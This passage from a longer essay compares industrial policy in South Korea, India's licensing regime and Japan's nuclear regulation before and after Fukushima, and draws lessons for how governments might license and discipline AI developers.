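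Personal ties could also help a firm get state support. *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy* (Kim, Lee and Shin, 2021) notes that some leading business groups received preferential treatment. Park favoured Hyundai's founder with contracts for bridges, dams and roads, and Hyundai's construction company supported its carmaker until the carmaker could compete.

Park wanted heavy industry to provide well over half of all exports by the early 1980s. Its share rose from 13 per cent in 1973 to 37 per cent in 1979 by Choi and Levchenko's count, still far short of the target. The head of Park's intelligence service assassinated him in October 1979. The next government cut back the special loans and tax breaks and often forced firms to merge, to undo what it regarded as excessive investment.

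### What the drive achieved

Three recent studies use the sudden start and end of the drive to estimate its effects. Lane compares targeted with untargeted manufacturing industries from 1967 to 1986. Output in the two groups had moved together before 1973, so the gap that opened afterwards is probably an effect of the policy. Output grew over 100 per cent more in targeted industries than in the others, and output per worker was more than 15 per cent higher.

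Exports took longer to respond. Targeted products became 10 percentage points more likely to reach a comparative advantage, meaning a larger share of Korea's exports than of the world's. Much of this gain appeared only in the 1980s, so a review in 1979 would not have shown it. Industries that bought materials from the targeted ones also grew faster. Lane does not count what the drive cost or ask whether the money could have done more elsewhere.

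Choi and Levchenko follow individual firms for much longer. They collected the foreign loan contracts from Korea's national archives and matched them with company accounts. Officials may have picked firms that would have grown anyway, so comparing firms that got loans with firms that did not could mislead. Choi and Levchenko therefore compare the difference between heavy industry and other industries in the regions the drive favoured with the same difference in the rest of the country.

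Choi and Levchenko find that doubling a firm's subsidised credit in the 1970s raised its sales growth between 1982 and 2009 by 8.3 percentage points in total, or about 0.3 points a year. The average loan ran for only six years, so most of this growth came long after the support had ended. The firms had also become more productive, and there is no sign that they just charged higher prices. They explain this by learning by doing. A firm learns to lower its costs by producing more, but a firm short of credit can't expand enough to learn quickly.

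The paper's model implies that Koreans would have been 3 to 4 per cent worse off without the drive. NBER's *South Korea's Industrial Policy* (2021), which summarised an earlier version of the paper, gave a gain of 22 to 31 per cent. The long-run effect on firms seems fairly secure, but the size of this revision is a reason for caution about the figure for the whole economy.

Kim and colleagues examine individual factories and reach a less favourable conclusion. They compare targeted industries in the provinces that hosted the new complexes with untargeted industries in the other provinces. Their main measure is total factor productivity, a factory's output after allowing for the labour and capital it uses. The average factory in the targeted group improved faster than the average factory in the untargeted group, but the advantage disappeared when larger factories were given more weight. Money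 and workers had not gone mainly to the factories that used them best.

The targeted industries also became much more concentrated. The top tenth of factories produced 65 per cent of the targeted group's value added in 1968 and 93 per cent in 1978. In the comparison group, the figure stayed at around 82 per cent.

To measure the waste, Kim and colleagues look at how much revenue each factory earned from its labour and capital. In a well-functioning market, labour and capital should move to the factories where they earn more, so returns should become similar across factories. In the targeted group they moved further apart. Kim and colleagues estimate that productivity there would have been about 40 per cent higher in 1980 if this had not happened. The estimate assumes that the gaps reflect bad allocation, but a new shipyard still filling its order book would show similar gaps. Factory-level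 capital data are also missing for 1969 to 1977.

All three studies find that the targeted industries or firms grew much faster, that the effect outlasted Park, and that productivity rose in individual firms or factories. They disagree about whether whole industries became more productive. Lane finds a gentle rise in total factor productivity that became clear only after 1979, while Kim and colleagues find no difference from the comparison group. Both find that output per worker rose, but that can happen simply because each worker has more machinery.

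Choi and Levchenko also include only firms that existed before the drive, whereas Kim and colleagues find that factories opened during the drive account for most of the unequal returns. The two groups overlap because an old firm could open a new factory, but established firms may have used their loans well while much of the waste occurred among newcomers.

These studies estimate the effects of the support and provide much stronger evidence for subsidies than Beason and Weinstein found in Japan. But they can't show whether discipline produced the gains, because none compares firms that faced strict targets with firms that faced loose ones. The findings on misallocation suggest that discipline was incomplete even under Park. If officials had consistently moved credit from weak performers to strong ones, the gap between them should have narrowed.

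### Too large to let fail

The *chaebol*, large business groups that usually belong to one family and own companies in many industries, were the winners of the 1970s. Vittas and Cho write that it was not uncommon during that decade for a group to triple the number of its companies through acquisitions. When export markets for ships and construction collapsed in the early 1980s, heavy industry had too much capacity. By then the largest firms were too important for the government to let them go bankrupt, so it gave them considerable financial support.

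Signs of the problem had appeared while Park was still in power. In August 1972, when many firms could not pay their debts, a presidential decree cancelled their contracts with informal lenders and imposed easier terms. Firms reported loans under the decree equal to 30 per cent of domestic credit. Park's government pressed individual exporters hard over their sales but protected borrowers as a group from the consequences of borrowing too much.

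State ownership of the banks made bailouts hard to avoid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm owes a state bank 100 and the bank would recover 40 if the firm closed, for a loss of 60. If the bank lends another 20 and the firm recovers, the bank loses nothing. If the firm fails anyway, the bank loses 80. Lending has the lower expected loss whenever the firm's chance of recovery is above one in four. The same calculation applies the next year, with a larger debt. A government that also counts lost jobs and exports will lend at even worse odds.

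Hong observes that private lenders were keener to lend to a group with preferential bank loans because it looked much less likely to go bankrupt. State banks had little reason to check projects carefully if the government would rescue the borrower. Years of support had made V in the inequality very large, but had also pushed w, the chance of withdrawal, towards zero for the biggest firms.

### Political payments and the Kukje group

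The political scientist David Kang's *Bad Loans to Good Friends* (2002) gives a less flattering explanation of why the system worked for as long as it did. Kang argues that businesses paid politicians heavily throughout the period of fast growth, and that politicians steered credit to those who paid. In his account, Korea avoided the worst effects because a small number of politicians and business families held each other hostage. The government could ruin any business group by stopping its credit, but it relied on the groups for economic growth and political money, so it could not demand too much from them.

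Unlike Evans's embedded autonomy, Kang's account does not depend much on good officials, because the balance of power limited corruption. It also explains how Amsden could find pervasive corruption alongside discipline. If every large group paid, payment could not decide everything, so performance still counted. It is harder to establish whether performance decided who got credit, because neither side kept honest records of the exchange.

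The government could use its power over credit to break up a chaebol. The Kukje group had grown from a rubber-shoe business in Busan into about the seventh-largest chaebol. In February 1985 the government of Chun Doo-hwan, the general who took power after Park's death, had Kukje's main bank break up the group, and other firms took over its companies. Officials said Kukje had borrowed recklessly and was insolvent.

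Kukje's chairman, Yang Chung-mo, said the real reason was political. He said he had given too little to foundations linked to President Chun and had offended him by arriving late for a dinner. In 1988 Hyundai's founder told a parliamentary inquiry that businesses had felt pressure to donate to one of these foundations.

Both explanations could be true. Kukje was deep in debt, but so were other groups that the government rescued. Kukje's debts made it easy for the government to destroy, though the government's motive may have been political. Other chaebol had good reason to conclude that loyalty mattered at least as much as sound finances. A high w does little for the public if nobody can tell which failure the state is punishing.

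In 1993 South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled the break-up unconstitutional because the finance ministry had directed it through the bank without legal authority. The ruling did not bring the group back, but it meant later governments would need a law, a contract or a court to use credit this way.

### Hanbo and the crisis of 1997

Mass protests forced the government to accept direct presidential elections in 1987. Kang argues that democracy then shifted power towards business, because politicians needed more money for competitive elections while the state had fewer ways to threaten the firms that supplied it. Private finance companies, which did not have to make policy loans, had also grown quickly, so policy loans had shrunk to about 30 per cent of domestic credit.

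The Hanbo Steel case shows how little of the old discipline remained. Hanbo Steel's parent group was about the fourteenth-largest chaebol and borrowed around $6 billion, largely to build a steelworks at Dangjin on the west coast. Banks kept lending long after its finances had become hopeless. When they stopped in January 1997, the company collapsed. Courts later jailed Hanbo's founder for bribing politicians and bankers to keep the loans coming, and also jailed several of the people he had bribed.

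Hanbo looked like a Korean industrial policy project, with a large steel plant and loans that officials encouraged. But nobody seems to have made the loans depend on results, because Hanbo had paid bribes.

More large groups failed in 1997, including the owner of the carmaker Kia. By the end of the year the thirty largest groups had debts of about five times their equity. Korean banks had borrowed heavily abroad through short-term loans, and when foreign lenders refused to renew them, the country nearly ran out of foreign currency. In December the government accepted a rescue of about $57 billion led by the International Monetary Fund.

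Many economists blamed the crisis on decades of directed credit, which had taught banks and firms to expect a rescue. Ha-Joon Chang and colleagues reply in *Interpreting the Korean Crisis* (1998) that the developmental state had largely gone by then. In the 1990s the government had stopped coordinating large investments and let finance companies borrow abroad with little supervision. The two accounts are compatible, because the government had given up most of its control over what firms did with credit, but lenders still believed that it would not let the biggest groups fail. When it let some of them fail in 1997, lenders quickly lost that belief, and healthier borrowers suffered too.

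### Did the discipline depend on dictatorship?

Park could do things that an elected government would find difficult. He took over the banks within months of a coup and cancelled private debts by decree. Shortly before the heavy industry drive, he suspended the constitution and gave himself almost unlimited power. Lane argues that the threat from North Korea and top-down decisions made the policy coherent and limited lobbyists' influence. One could conclude from this that only a dictator could have made Korean firms obey.

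The timing does not fit this very well. *Korea's Rapid Export Expansion in the 1960s* (Yoo 2017) dates the start of the export boom to 1961 and attributes it to a reform of the foreign exchange system that February. An elected government was in office then, three months before Park's coup. In his early years, Park put heavier industry for the home market ahead of exports and refused to devalue the currency.

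*From Hermit Kingdom to Miracle on the Han* describes how the United States withheld aid to press for reform, and how the government resisted until it committed itself to exports in 1964. Korea's government therefore faced conditions on its own support before it disciplined its firms. Washington had leverage because Park badly needed the aid and Washington could credibly refuse it.

The monthly meetings also began while Park faced contested elections, which he won in 1963, 1967 and 1971. The larger and more wasteful heavy industry drive came after he had abolished contested elections. Another military government carried out most of the rescues of the 1980s, so the too-big-to-fail problem was already serious before South Korea became a democracy in 1987. Japan's wool scheme operated under an elected government.

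Authoritarian power probably made the Korean system quicker to build and harder for firms to resist. But the threat of losing credit was powerful because firms had few other sources of it, and democracies can create the same dependence. After the Second World War, elected French governments also owned the largest banks and directed much of the country's credit. Authoritarian power also did not make the Korean government's threats fairer or more consistent, as its treatment of Kukje's chairman showed.

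A democracy could copy the parts of the system that worked best in the 1960s. It could publish a few targets, have a senior minister review them every month, and pay support in stages so that a weak firm automatically loses the next payment. South Korea has since used elimination rounds in its state-backed contest among AI developers. A democracy could also write the penalty into the contract in advance, which would meet the Constitutional Court's objection in the Kukje case.

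A government bound by the rule of law could not break up a company with a telephone call to its bank, and it would struggle to stop firms from raising money abroad. The second limit matters a great deal for AI, because a frontier developer with billions in private investment is more like Sanko Steamship than a Korean manufacturer in 1975. Control over scarce compute or land for data centres might give a government more influence than loans would.

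The transfer of Shinjin's holdings suggests one way to keep such a threat credible as the stakes grow. If a government owns a data centre and leases it to a developer, it can move the lease to another company when the first one skips its safety tests. The public would keep the machines, so a minister would have less reason to overlook the skipped tests. This would work only while another company could use the machines, so the government would have to keep any one developer from becoming the only plausible tenant.

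## India, 1951 to 1991: industrial licences without enforced performance

India's government controlled private industry at least as tightly as South Korea's did, and started about ten years earlier. From 1952 a firm needed a licence for most large investments in manufacturing. Officials looked closely at what a firm proposed to build, but paid little attention to what it did afterwards. A licence could therefore be useful to a large company even if it never built the factory.

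### Who needed a licence

The *Industries (Development and Regulation) Act, 1951* listed the industries under central control and required firms in them to get a licence to open a factory, expand one substantially, move it or make a new kind of product. The rules applied to factories with at least 50 workers, or 100 if they used no power. The government exempted new factories below a certain investment, and raised the limit from 500,000 rupees to 2.5 million between 1960 and 1964. Existing licensed firms got no such exemption and needed a licence for every new product, even one that required no new machinery.

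A Licensing Committee of officials made a recommendation to the government on each application. Most projects also needed imported machinery, so the firm then had to ask the Capital Goods Committee for foreign currency. Mehta's *Industrial Licensing* (1969) counts 998 licences in the first five-year plan, 4,794 in the second and 4,560 in the third.

From 1962 the industry ministry sorted products into three lists and revised them every six months. Officials licensed products on the free list without consulting the committee, which judged applications for products on the merit list case by case. Officials could refuse every applicant for a product on the rejection list on the grounds that the country already had enough capacity. But they counted the capacity they had licensed, which could be much more than firms had built.

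An applicant for an industrial licence agreed to build the plant within a set time, and the licence could also fix its location and minimum size. Some projects won approval partly because they promised exports. But the licensing authorities did not check whether a plant reached its planned output or what that output cost.

The law provided for penalties. The government could revoke a licence if the firm had failed without reasonable cause to take effective steps towards building by the deadline, which the government could extend. Once the firm had taken those steps, the government could no longer change the licence. Other sections allowed the government to investigate a fall in output or an unjustified price rise, give the firm orders, and take over its management if the firm disobeyed.

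Officials seem to have made little use of these powers against idle licences. A government committee under T. Swaminathan reported in 1964 that monitoring was unsystematic and that licences often stayed unused for long periods, according to The 1991 Project's page on the *Final Report of the Industries Development Procedures Committee*. In a May 1967 debate in the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, a member complained that the Act's provisions "were not acted upon".

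Under Japan's wool scheme, a firm that missed its export plan got less foreign currency, whereas an Indian firm mainly had to get its project approved.

### Hazari and the House of Birla

In July 1966 India's Planning Commission asked R. K. Hazari, an economist at the University of Bombay, to review the licensing system. Hazari added up the investment figures in the Licensing Committee's papers, apparently the first time anyone had done so. His final report found that 28 big business houses, India's equivalent of the Korean chaebol, received 21 per cent of approvals and 38 per cent of approved investment between 1959 and June 1966. Birla alone, which had more than 300 companies, received about 14 per cent of the approved investment.

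The interim report, *Industrial Planning and Licensing Policy* (1966), shows that the Birla group made 938 applications between 1957 and June 1966, some of them counted more than once, for almost every industrial product that India could make. The committee approved 375. Of these, 80 received foreign currency for machinery, and another 80 needed no imports or used a separate procedure for cotton and coal. But 209 needed imports and showed no sign of having been cleared for them.

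Some applicants had almost no means of building anything. Manjushree Industries, a Birla company, held licences or letters of intent for acrylic fibre, bamboo pulp, steel castings and cotton spinning, but had a share capital of 5,000 rupees and negligible assets. Another applicant, Bikaner Commercial, obtained a licence to make industrial explosives, could not raise the money, and proposed to transfer the licence to a tea company under the same management.

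Unused licences could keep rivals out because officials counted licensed capacity, whether or not it had been built. Suppose, hypothetically, that planners want 100,000 tonnes of a chemical and license five plants of 20,000 tonnes each. One business house holds three of the licences and builds nothing, while two other firms build their plants. The country has 40,000 tonnes of capacity, but officials count 100,000 and reject the next applicant. The two firms can then charge more, and the house can decide later whether to build.

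Hazari thought it "to some extent legitimate to infer" that Birla was taking up licensable capacity in this way, but called it an open question whether this kept competitors out. The figure of 209 overstates the number of abandoned projects. Birla received foreign currency for 119 projects that did not appear in the licensing papers, so the two sets of records matched badly. About two-fifths of the 209 approvals dated from 1964 or later, and some of those projects may just have been slow. Hazari wrote that one would say Birla left about half its licences unused only "in a rash mood".

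Other firms had unused licences too. At the start of 1964, 251 licences had been held up for more than a year for lack of foreign currency. Large and medium-sized groups held only 47 of them, or 19 per cent, although they usually received nearly 30 per cent of private-sector approvals. *Analysis of Dutt Committee* (1969), a defence of the large houses, reports that 73 houses had 23.8 per cent of licences but only 9.3 per cent of the unused ones. Many licences probably went unused because India was short of foreign currency.

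The Dutt Committee, the official inquiry that this defence attacked, sided with Hazari. According to The 1991 Project's page on the *Report of the Industrial Licensing Policy Enquiry Committee*, it found that officials had colluded in giving one business house several licences in the same industry, often for too much capacity. There is good evidence that the rules let a firm shut out rivals by holding unused licences, and that Birla was well placed to do so, but the evidence that big houses in general hoarded licences more than other firms is weak.

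### Why Indian business escaped discipline

In *Reviving the Developmental State?* (2004), the sociologist Vivek Chibber argues that Indian business had made sure the administration would be weak, starting from the incentives of a firm in a protected market. India kept out imports so that local firms could replace them, and many products then had only a few local producers. Such a firm didn't need to become more efficient to keep its customers. It gained more by using its subsidies to enter a new product market before anyone else, which would explain why a business house might apply for licences in almost everything.

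Planners wanted firms to invest in industries that the country needed. Business leaders had called for planning even before independence in 1947, but by planning they meant protection and subsidies. They lobbied hard against giving planners control over private investment, and an investment slowdown added to the pressure. The Planning Commission ended up with little power over what firms did. According to Chibber, at least a quarter of subsidised investment at the height of planning went into products that the planners had banned.

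South Korea's equivalent, the Economic Planning Board, could overrule other ministries on industrial policy, as Vanaik notes in *Myths of the Permit Raj*, a review of Chibber's book. Chibber thinks Korean firms accepted this because they were exporting. Japanese companies came to Korea in the 1960s looking for partners, and brought credit and sales networks in the United States. These let Korean firms sell abroad, but to keep doing so they needed the state to help them master technology, coordinate investment and enforce quality standards. In the compliance inequality, exporting lowered C, because firms had to become efficient anyway, and raised V, because they needed the state's help.

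Sinha (2007), reviewing the book, considers its new archival evidence on the strength of Indian business in the 1940s and 1950s powerful. The Korean half of the argument is more doubtful. In *Class Politics, Competitiveness and the Developmental State*, Cammack (2007) objects that Park's government began disciplining business in 1961, before the 1965 turn to exports that Chibber uses to explain why firms accepted discipline. Cammack thinks firms had little choice, since the state provided 57.9 per cent of finance capital between 1962 and 1985 and controlled access to foreign exchange. The Korean state also disciplined steelmakers and other firms that produced mainly for the home market.

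Cammack's objection is convincing for 1961, when Korean businessmen were in no position to refuse. Exports may still explain why firms did not try harder to dismantle the system once they were richer. Under either explanation, an Indian business house with hundreds of companies could withhold investment until the government gave way, whereas a Korean firm that depended on state banks could not.

### The end of licensing

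If licences had kept competitors out, new factories should have appeared when the government abolished licensing. *The Unequal Effects of Liberalization* (Aghion, Burgess and colleagues, 2008) tested this with data from 1980 to 1997 on 16 states and an average of 64 industries in each. The government freed about a third of industries from licensing in 1985 and most of the others in 1991. Each reform followed the assassination of a leading politician and was largely unexpected, so firms had little chance to prepare.

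The number of factories in an industry rose by about 6 per cent after licensing ended, compared with industries that still needed licences. This is better evidence of exclusion than Hazari had, although it comes from a later period and doesn't show whether unused licences were the cause. Output rose by about 3 per cent on average, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The change in output differed widely between states, with rises in nine and falls in seven.

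To explain these differences, Aghion and colleagues looked at labour law. All states had started with the same 1947 act on industrial disputes and had amended it in different directions. Each amendment that favoured workers added one point to a state's score, and each that favoured employers took one away. They then estimated

ln y = a + h + b + θ × (d × r) + e

where y is the output of one industry in one state and year, d is 1 once the industry no longer needs licences, r is the state's labour score, and e is random error. The term a allows for lasting differences between industries in particular states, h for anything that affected an industry nationally in a given year, and b for anything that affected a whole state in that year. What remains is θ, which measures whether the same industry responded differently to the same reform in states with different labour laws.

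Each extra point in favour of workers reduced the effect of the reform on output by about 5 per cent (θ = −0.054). By 1997, output in Andhra Pradesh and Tamil Nadu, which had the most pro-employer laws, was around 10 per cent higher than if labour law had made no difference to the reform. In West Bengal, the most pro-worker state, it was 18 per cent lower. The result held after controlling for tariff cuts and foreign investment, and when using only the labour scores from 1980, before the reforms.

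Abolishing licences let more firms in, but whether an industry then grew depended on other conditions in the state where it operated. When the government abolished most licences in 1991, it kept them for a few industries, for reasons that included security, safety and hazardous products. The reformers still used licences to control dangerous production after they had stopped using them to plan the economy.

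### Licences to train or release AI models

A government could repeat India's mistake with AI if it approved a few companies to train very large models, based on their plans and reputation, and then rarely checked what they did. The approved companies would be protected from new competitors without having to be any more careful, and their size and contacts would help them get the next approval.

If licences instead depended on published tests for dangerous abilities and security, any developer that passed could get one, and would lose it by failing a later test or refusing to admit auditors. Officials would have no reason to reject a company on the grounds that others already served the market, so an unused licence would not keep anyone out. Published tests would also leave less room for favouritism, which critics suspect in the unpublished American review rules of 2026.

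Firms could still hoard licences that came with something scarce, such as a grid connection or time on a public supercomputer. India's law let officials revoke an unused licence but did not require them to, so revocation depended on officials being willing to start a dispute with a powerful firm. It would be safer if an unused allocation expired automatically on a fixed date.

Expensive tests can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. Exempting small developers would help, but India's exemption for small new factories did not help established firms that wanted to make a new product. Hazari thought some of these firms could have competed with the big business houses. The equivalent in AI would be a medium-sized developer that has nearly caught up with the leaders and whose models may be dangerous enough to need the tests. The government could run those tests at public expense,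 so the developer would pay only to fix any problems.

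## Nuclear power in Japan: one ministry as promoter and safety regulator

Japan's nuclear regulators, like India's licensing officials, examined a project closely before approving it and seldom forced changes afterwards. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which succeeded MITI in 2001, both promoted nuclear power and, through its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), judged whether the plants were safe. In March 2011 a tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). TEPCO and NISA had both known since 2006 that a high enough wave could cut off all the plant's electricity.

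### What the utilities received and owed

Japan's large utilities had regional monopolies. METI approved household prices that covered a utility's costs plus a return on its assets, so a company could expect to recover the cost of a reactor, with a profit, from customers who could not switch supplier. Under three laws passed in 1974, the state taxed electricity and gave grants to towns that accepted power plants. A 1961 law made operators' liability for nuclear damage unlimited but provided for government help if claims exceeded their insurance.

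In return, the utilities built the reactors that national energy plans called for. They needed a permit for each reactor and had to follow official design guides and admit inspectors. But their prices, the grants and the state's backing did not depend on how safely they ran their plants. V in the compliance inequality was very large, yet the government had tied almost none of it to safety. Its main threat was to shut a reactor, which would also have damaged its own energy policy.

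Utilities' customers paid for much of the equipment, so the price of a seawall was only part of C, the cost of complying. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (NAIIC, 2012), by a commission that Japan's parliament appointed, says utilities fought new rules because upgrades could interrupt the operation of existing reactors and because admitting that a plant needed them could help opponents who sued to close it.

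NISA had about 260 people working on nuclear safety, about 100 of them stationed near the plants. It belonged to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, the part of METI that promoted nuclear power. METI moved most of its officials to a new post every two or three years, so few became experts. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office, with a staff of about 100, checked NISA's work and wrote the guides NISA applied. These details come from *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter in the 2012 report of a second inquiry, set up by the cabinet.

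### The falsified inspection records

In 2000 an engineer who had inspected reactors for General Electric told the ministry that TEPCO had concealed damage at Fukushima Daiichi. Officials passed his name to TEPCO. The public heard nothing until 29 August 2002, when NISA announced that the company had falsified records of its voluntary inspections. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 all 17 of its reactors were shut down for checks. The state could therefore punish even its largest utility, at least once a scandal was public.

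The Diet then made utilities record these inspections and raised the penalties for breaches. NISA also began to legally require a broad safety review of each plant every ten years. But it stopped asking outside experts to evaluate the risk calculations that utilities prepared for these reviews. Shunsuke Kondo, the professor who chaired NISA's advisory panel, told the cabinet's inquiry that officials were preoccupied with restoring the credibility of regulation.

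In 2006 another utility admitted falsifying data, and NISA ordered every power company to search its records. An expert group on using risk calculations in regulation then stopped meeting for almost four years. NISA had become better at finding false paperwork but was paying less attention to what could cause a meltdown.

### The tsunami estimates of 2008

A month before the scandal broke, the government's earthquake research body warned that a magnitude-8 earthquake could cause a large tsunami anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its earthquake guide, and NISA told utilities to check their existing plants against it.

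What TEPCO did next became public mainly through a criminal trial that began in 2017. In *TEPCO and its governance*, Okuyama (2026) reconstructs the decisions from the testimony. In spring 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a wave of up to 15.7 metres could hit Fukushima Daiichi. The plant was designed for waves of less than 6 metres, and its four oldest reactors stood on ground only 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO's civil engineers began studying a breakwater and a seawall.

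On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to research the question and to keep the old assumption in the meantime. One of the engineers testified that he "lost heart". His manager understood the decision as buying time. A year later the group proposed a team from several departments to work on protection. Muto's decision had left the wave height undecided, and a colleague objected that manufacturers could hardly design protection without that figure, which contributed to a further delay.

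TEPCO still maintains that it acted reasonably on the science of the time. Seismologists did disagree about the warning, and in 2006 the government's own disaster council had left this type of earthquake out of its plans. That uncertainty was a fair reason to wait before building a huge seawall, but a weak excuse for doing nothing. Japan Atomic Power, a company partly owned by TEPCO, flood-proofed buildings at its Tokai Daini plant in 2008 and 2009 for 33 million yen, roughly $350,000. TEPCO conceded in its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) that waterproof battery rooms or back-up power sources might have prevented the worst of the accident.

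TEPCO's own figures also supported cheap protection. By the end of 2010, its engineers may have known of an estimate that a wave would exceed 10 metres slightly less than once in 10,000 years. They knew such a wave would almost certainly destroy the power supply and damage the reactors. The regulators' rough goal was that a reactor's containment should fail no more than once in 100,000 years. TEPCO's published figure of 1 to 1.5 failures in 100 million years excluded earthquakes and tsunamis.

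The government now expects the accident to cost more than 20 trillion yen. At a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, that is an expected loss of about 2 billion yen a year, so a measure that cost 1 billion yen and halved the risk would have paid for itself in a year. Nobody had this damage figure in 2008. Much of the loss also fell on residents and taxpayers, so a manager who counted only TEPCO's share would have seen less reason to act.

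NISA could have forced TEPCO to act. It had set a June 2009 deadline for the earthquake checks, but it let TEPCO postpone its own deadline to January 2016. NISA also accepted interim reports that covered only some of the equipment and left tsunamis for later. On 3 March 2011, TEPCO asked the education ministry to soften a draft statement about huge tsunamis in the region's past, and officials started to revise the text. TEPCO did not tell NISA about its 15.7-metre tsunami estimate until 7 March, four days before the accident.

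Better detection would have helped, because TEPCO kept its most alarming estimate to itself for nearly three years. But NISA already knew that a wave reaching the site could cut all power, and it did not require TEPCO to act. The larger problem was that w, the chance that NISA would act on what it knew, was low.

### Voluntary measures against severe accidents

In 1992 the Nuclear Safety Commission left it to the utilities to prepare for severe accidents, which go beyond what a plant's designers allowed for and may melt the fuel. The utilities' plans covered equipment failures and operators' mistakes but not earthquakes or tsunamis. NAIIC found that some of the emergency equipment was less robust than the equipment it was meant to back up.

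The rules for a total loss of mains and generator power show how the voluntary system worked. Japan's design guide required a plant to cope for only about 30 minutes, while American rules required two to eight hours, depending on the plant. In the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission's staff asked utilities to explain in writing why 30 minutes was enough. The commission's 1993 report closely resembled TEPCO's answer. The cabinet's inquiry called this inappropriate, but noted that Japanese plants could actually cope for at least five hours on batteries. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded most of the batteries as well.

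After the attacks of September 2001, American regulators ordered nuclear plants to prepare for losing large areas of the site to fire or explosion. NAIIC thinks the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed these measures on and TEPCO had adopted them. That judgment is a little harsh on NISA, because the Americans kept the order secret and in 2008 offered Japanese visitors a briefing only on condition that they take no notes. But NISA knew enough to start its own study, and by 2011 it had still not involved the utilities.

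Promoting nuclear power made it awkward to tighten safety rules. NISA's head, Nobuaki Terasaka, told the cabinet's inquiry that it was hard to discuss severe accidents with people near the plants. Officials had always told them that the plants were safe, so new safety equipment looked like an admission that the plants had been unsafe. METI needed these towns to accept reactors, so its own safety agency had a reason to avoid asking for improvements.

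By 2010 NISA was moving towards compulsory rules, and the utilities' federation was lobbying to slow it down. NISA planned a public meeting on the subject for 18 March 2011.

### The accident and the two inquiries

The earthquake of 11 March cut the mains power to Fukushima Daiichi. About fifty minutes later the tsunami flooded the site to a level of 14 metres and destroyed generators, batteries and cooling pumps. Fuel melted in three reactors, and hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings. The government ordered 146,520 people to leave, and 60 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died that month from complications of the evacuation.

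The cabinet opened its inquiry in May 2011, but opposition parties doubted that it would be independent. In October the Diet passed a law creating NAIIC, the first commission of its kind in Japan's constitutional history. Its ten members could demand documents and ask the Diet to use its investigative powers. They interviewed 1,167 people and held most of their hearings in public. The cabinet's inquiry interviewed 772 people, mostly in private, and had no power to compel anyone, according to *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), a comparison of the investigations.

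NISA failed to respond to several requests from NAIIC for documents about the 30-minute rule. NAIIC got them only by invoking its legal right to demand them.

NAIIC concluded that the accident was "manmade" and that the utilities had captured their regulators. It blamed the regulators' lack of expertise and the interest they shared with the utilities in avoiding any finding that might close a reactor or help a lawsuit. Both had told the public that nuclear power was safe. Former METI officials took jobs at utilities, but this kind of capture could happen without such moves.

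NAIIC attributes the 30-minute exchange to NISA, although the cabinet's inquiry shows it took place about eight years before NISA existed. The staff who asked for the explanation probably belonged to the Science and Technology Agency, outside the industry ministry. Separating the regulator from METI would therefore not have been enough to prevent the exchange.

The commission's chairman, the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, gave a broader explanation in a preface. He called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed habits such as "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority. Scientific American found the preface "curiously abstract". GEPR (2012), a Japanese energy policy site, accepted that capture had occurred but objected that a cultural explanation would imply that plants in other countries were safe.

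GEPR's objection is convincing. Culture cannot explain why Japan Atomic Power flood-proofed its buildings when TEPCO did not. Okuyama compares Muto's decision to the one made before the American space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, when managers at a rocket manufacturer overruled their engineers. NAIIC's own evidence is mostly about incentives and weak rules, and Kurokawa later co-wrote an article describing the Fukushima accident as a failure of governance.

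The cabinet's inquiry put more weight on overwork. NISA spent its first decade responding to one accident or scandal after another, while also regulating gas appliances and petrochemical plants. The inquiry considered NISA's independence "practically ensured" because the Nuclear Safety Commission checked its work, but that is hard to accept, since the commission had made severe-accident measures voluntary. Overwork and capture can also reinforce each other, because an agency with too few experts has to rely on the companies' experts.

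The inquiries disagreed about the earthquake too. NAIIC thought it might have damaged one reactor before the tsunami arrived, while the cabinet's inquiry, the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, found this unlikely. The committee's *Final Report on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations* (2012) recommended the same main reform as NAIIC, an independent regulator, and urged the government to prepare for disasters of this size however improbable they seemed.

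TEPCO itself survived because, like the largest Korean chaebol, it was too important to close. The government financed its compensation payments and took a majority of its shares in 2012. Courts acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence, and in 2025 an appeal court overturned an order for former directors to pay the company 13 trillion yen.

### A separate regulator

In September 2012 the government replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The authority is administratively part of the environment ministry, but its five commissioners make decisions independently, and the Diet must approve their appointment. Most of its first staff came from NISA, so the reform relied mainly on new powers.

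The new standards of July 2013 made severe-accident measures compulsory and required stronger protection against earthquakes and tsunamis. They also applied to existing reactors, a requirement called backfitting. A utility now had to prove that a reactor met the standards before restarting it, so delaying safety improvements, which had saved utilities money before 2011, now cost them money.

The authority has enforced its rules. In March 2020 Kyushu Electric had to shut a reactor at its Sendai plant because it missed the deadline for building a back-up control centre in case of terrorist attacks. In 2021 the authority barred TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant after security failures and kept the ban for more than two years. In 2024 it rejected a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

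The authority still relies partly on insiders to detect problems. In January 2026 it halted its review of the Hamaoka plant after Chubu Electric admitted that it might have selected earthquake data improperly. A whistleblower had alerted the authority the year before.

Before the accident, Japan's 54 reactors supplied about a quarter of its electricity. From September 2013 to August 2015 none were running, and by early 2026 utilities had restarted 15. TEPCO restarted its first, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in January 2026, more than eight years after the reactor passed its main safety review. Local governments also had to agree to restarts, and courts stopped some reactors, so the authority was not responsible for all of the delay.

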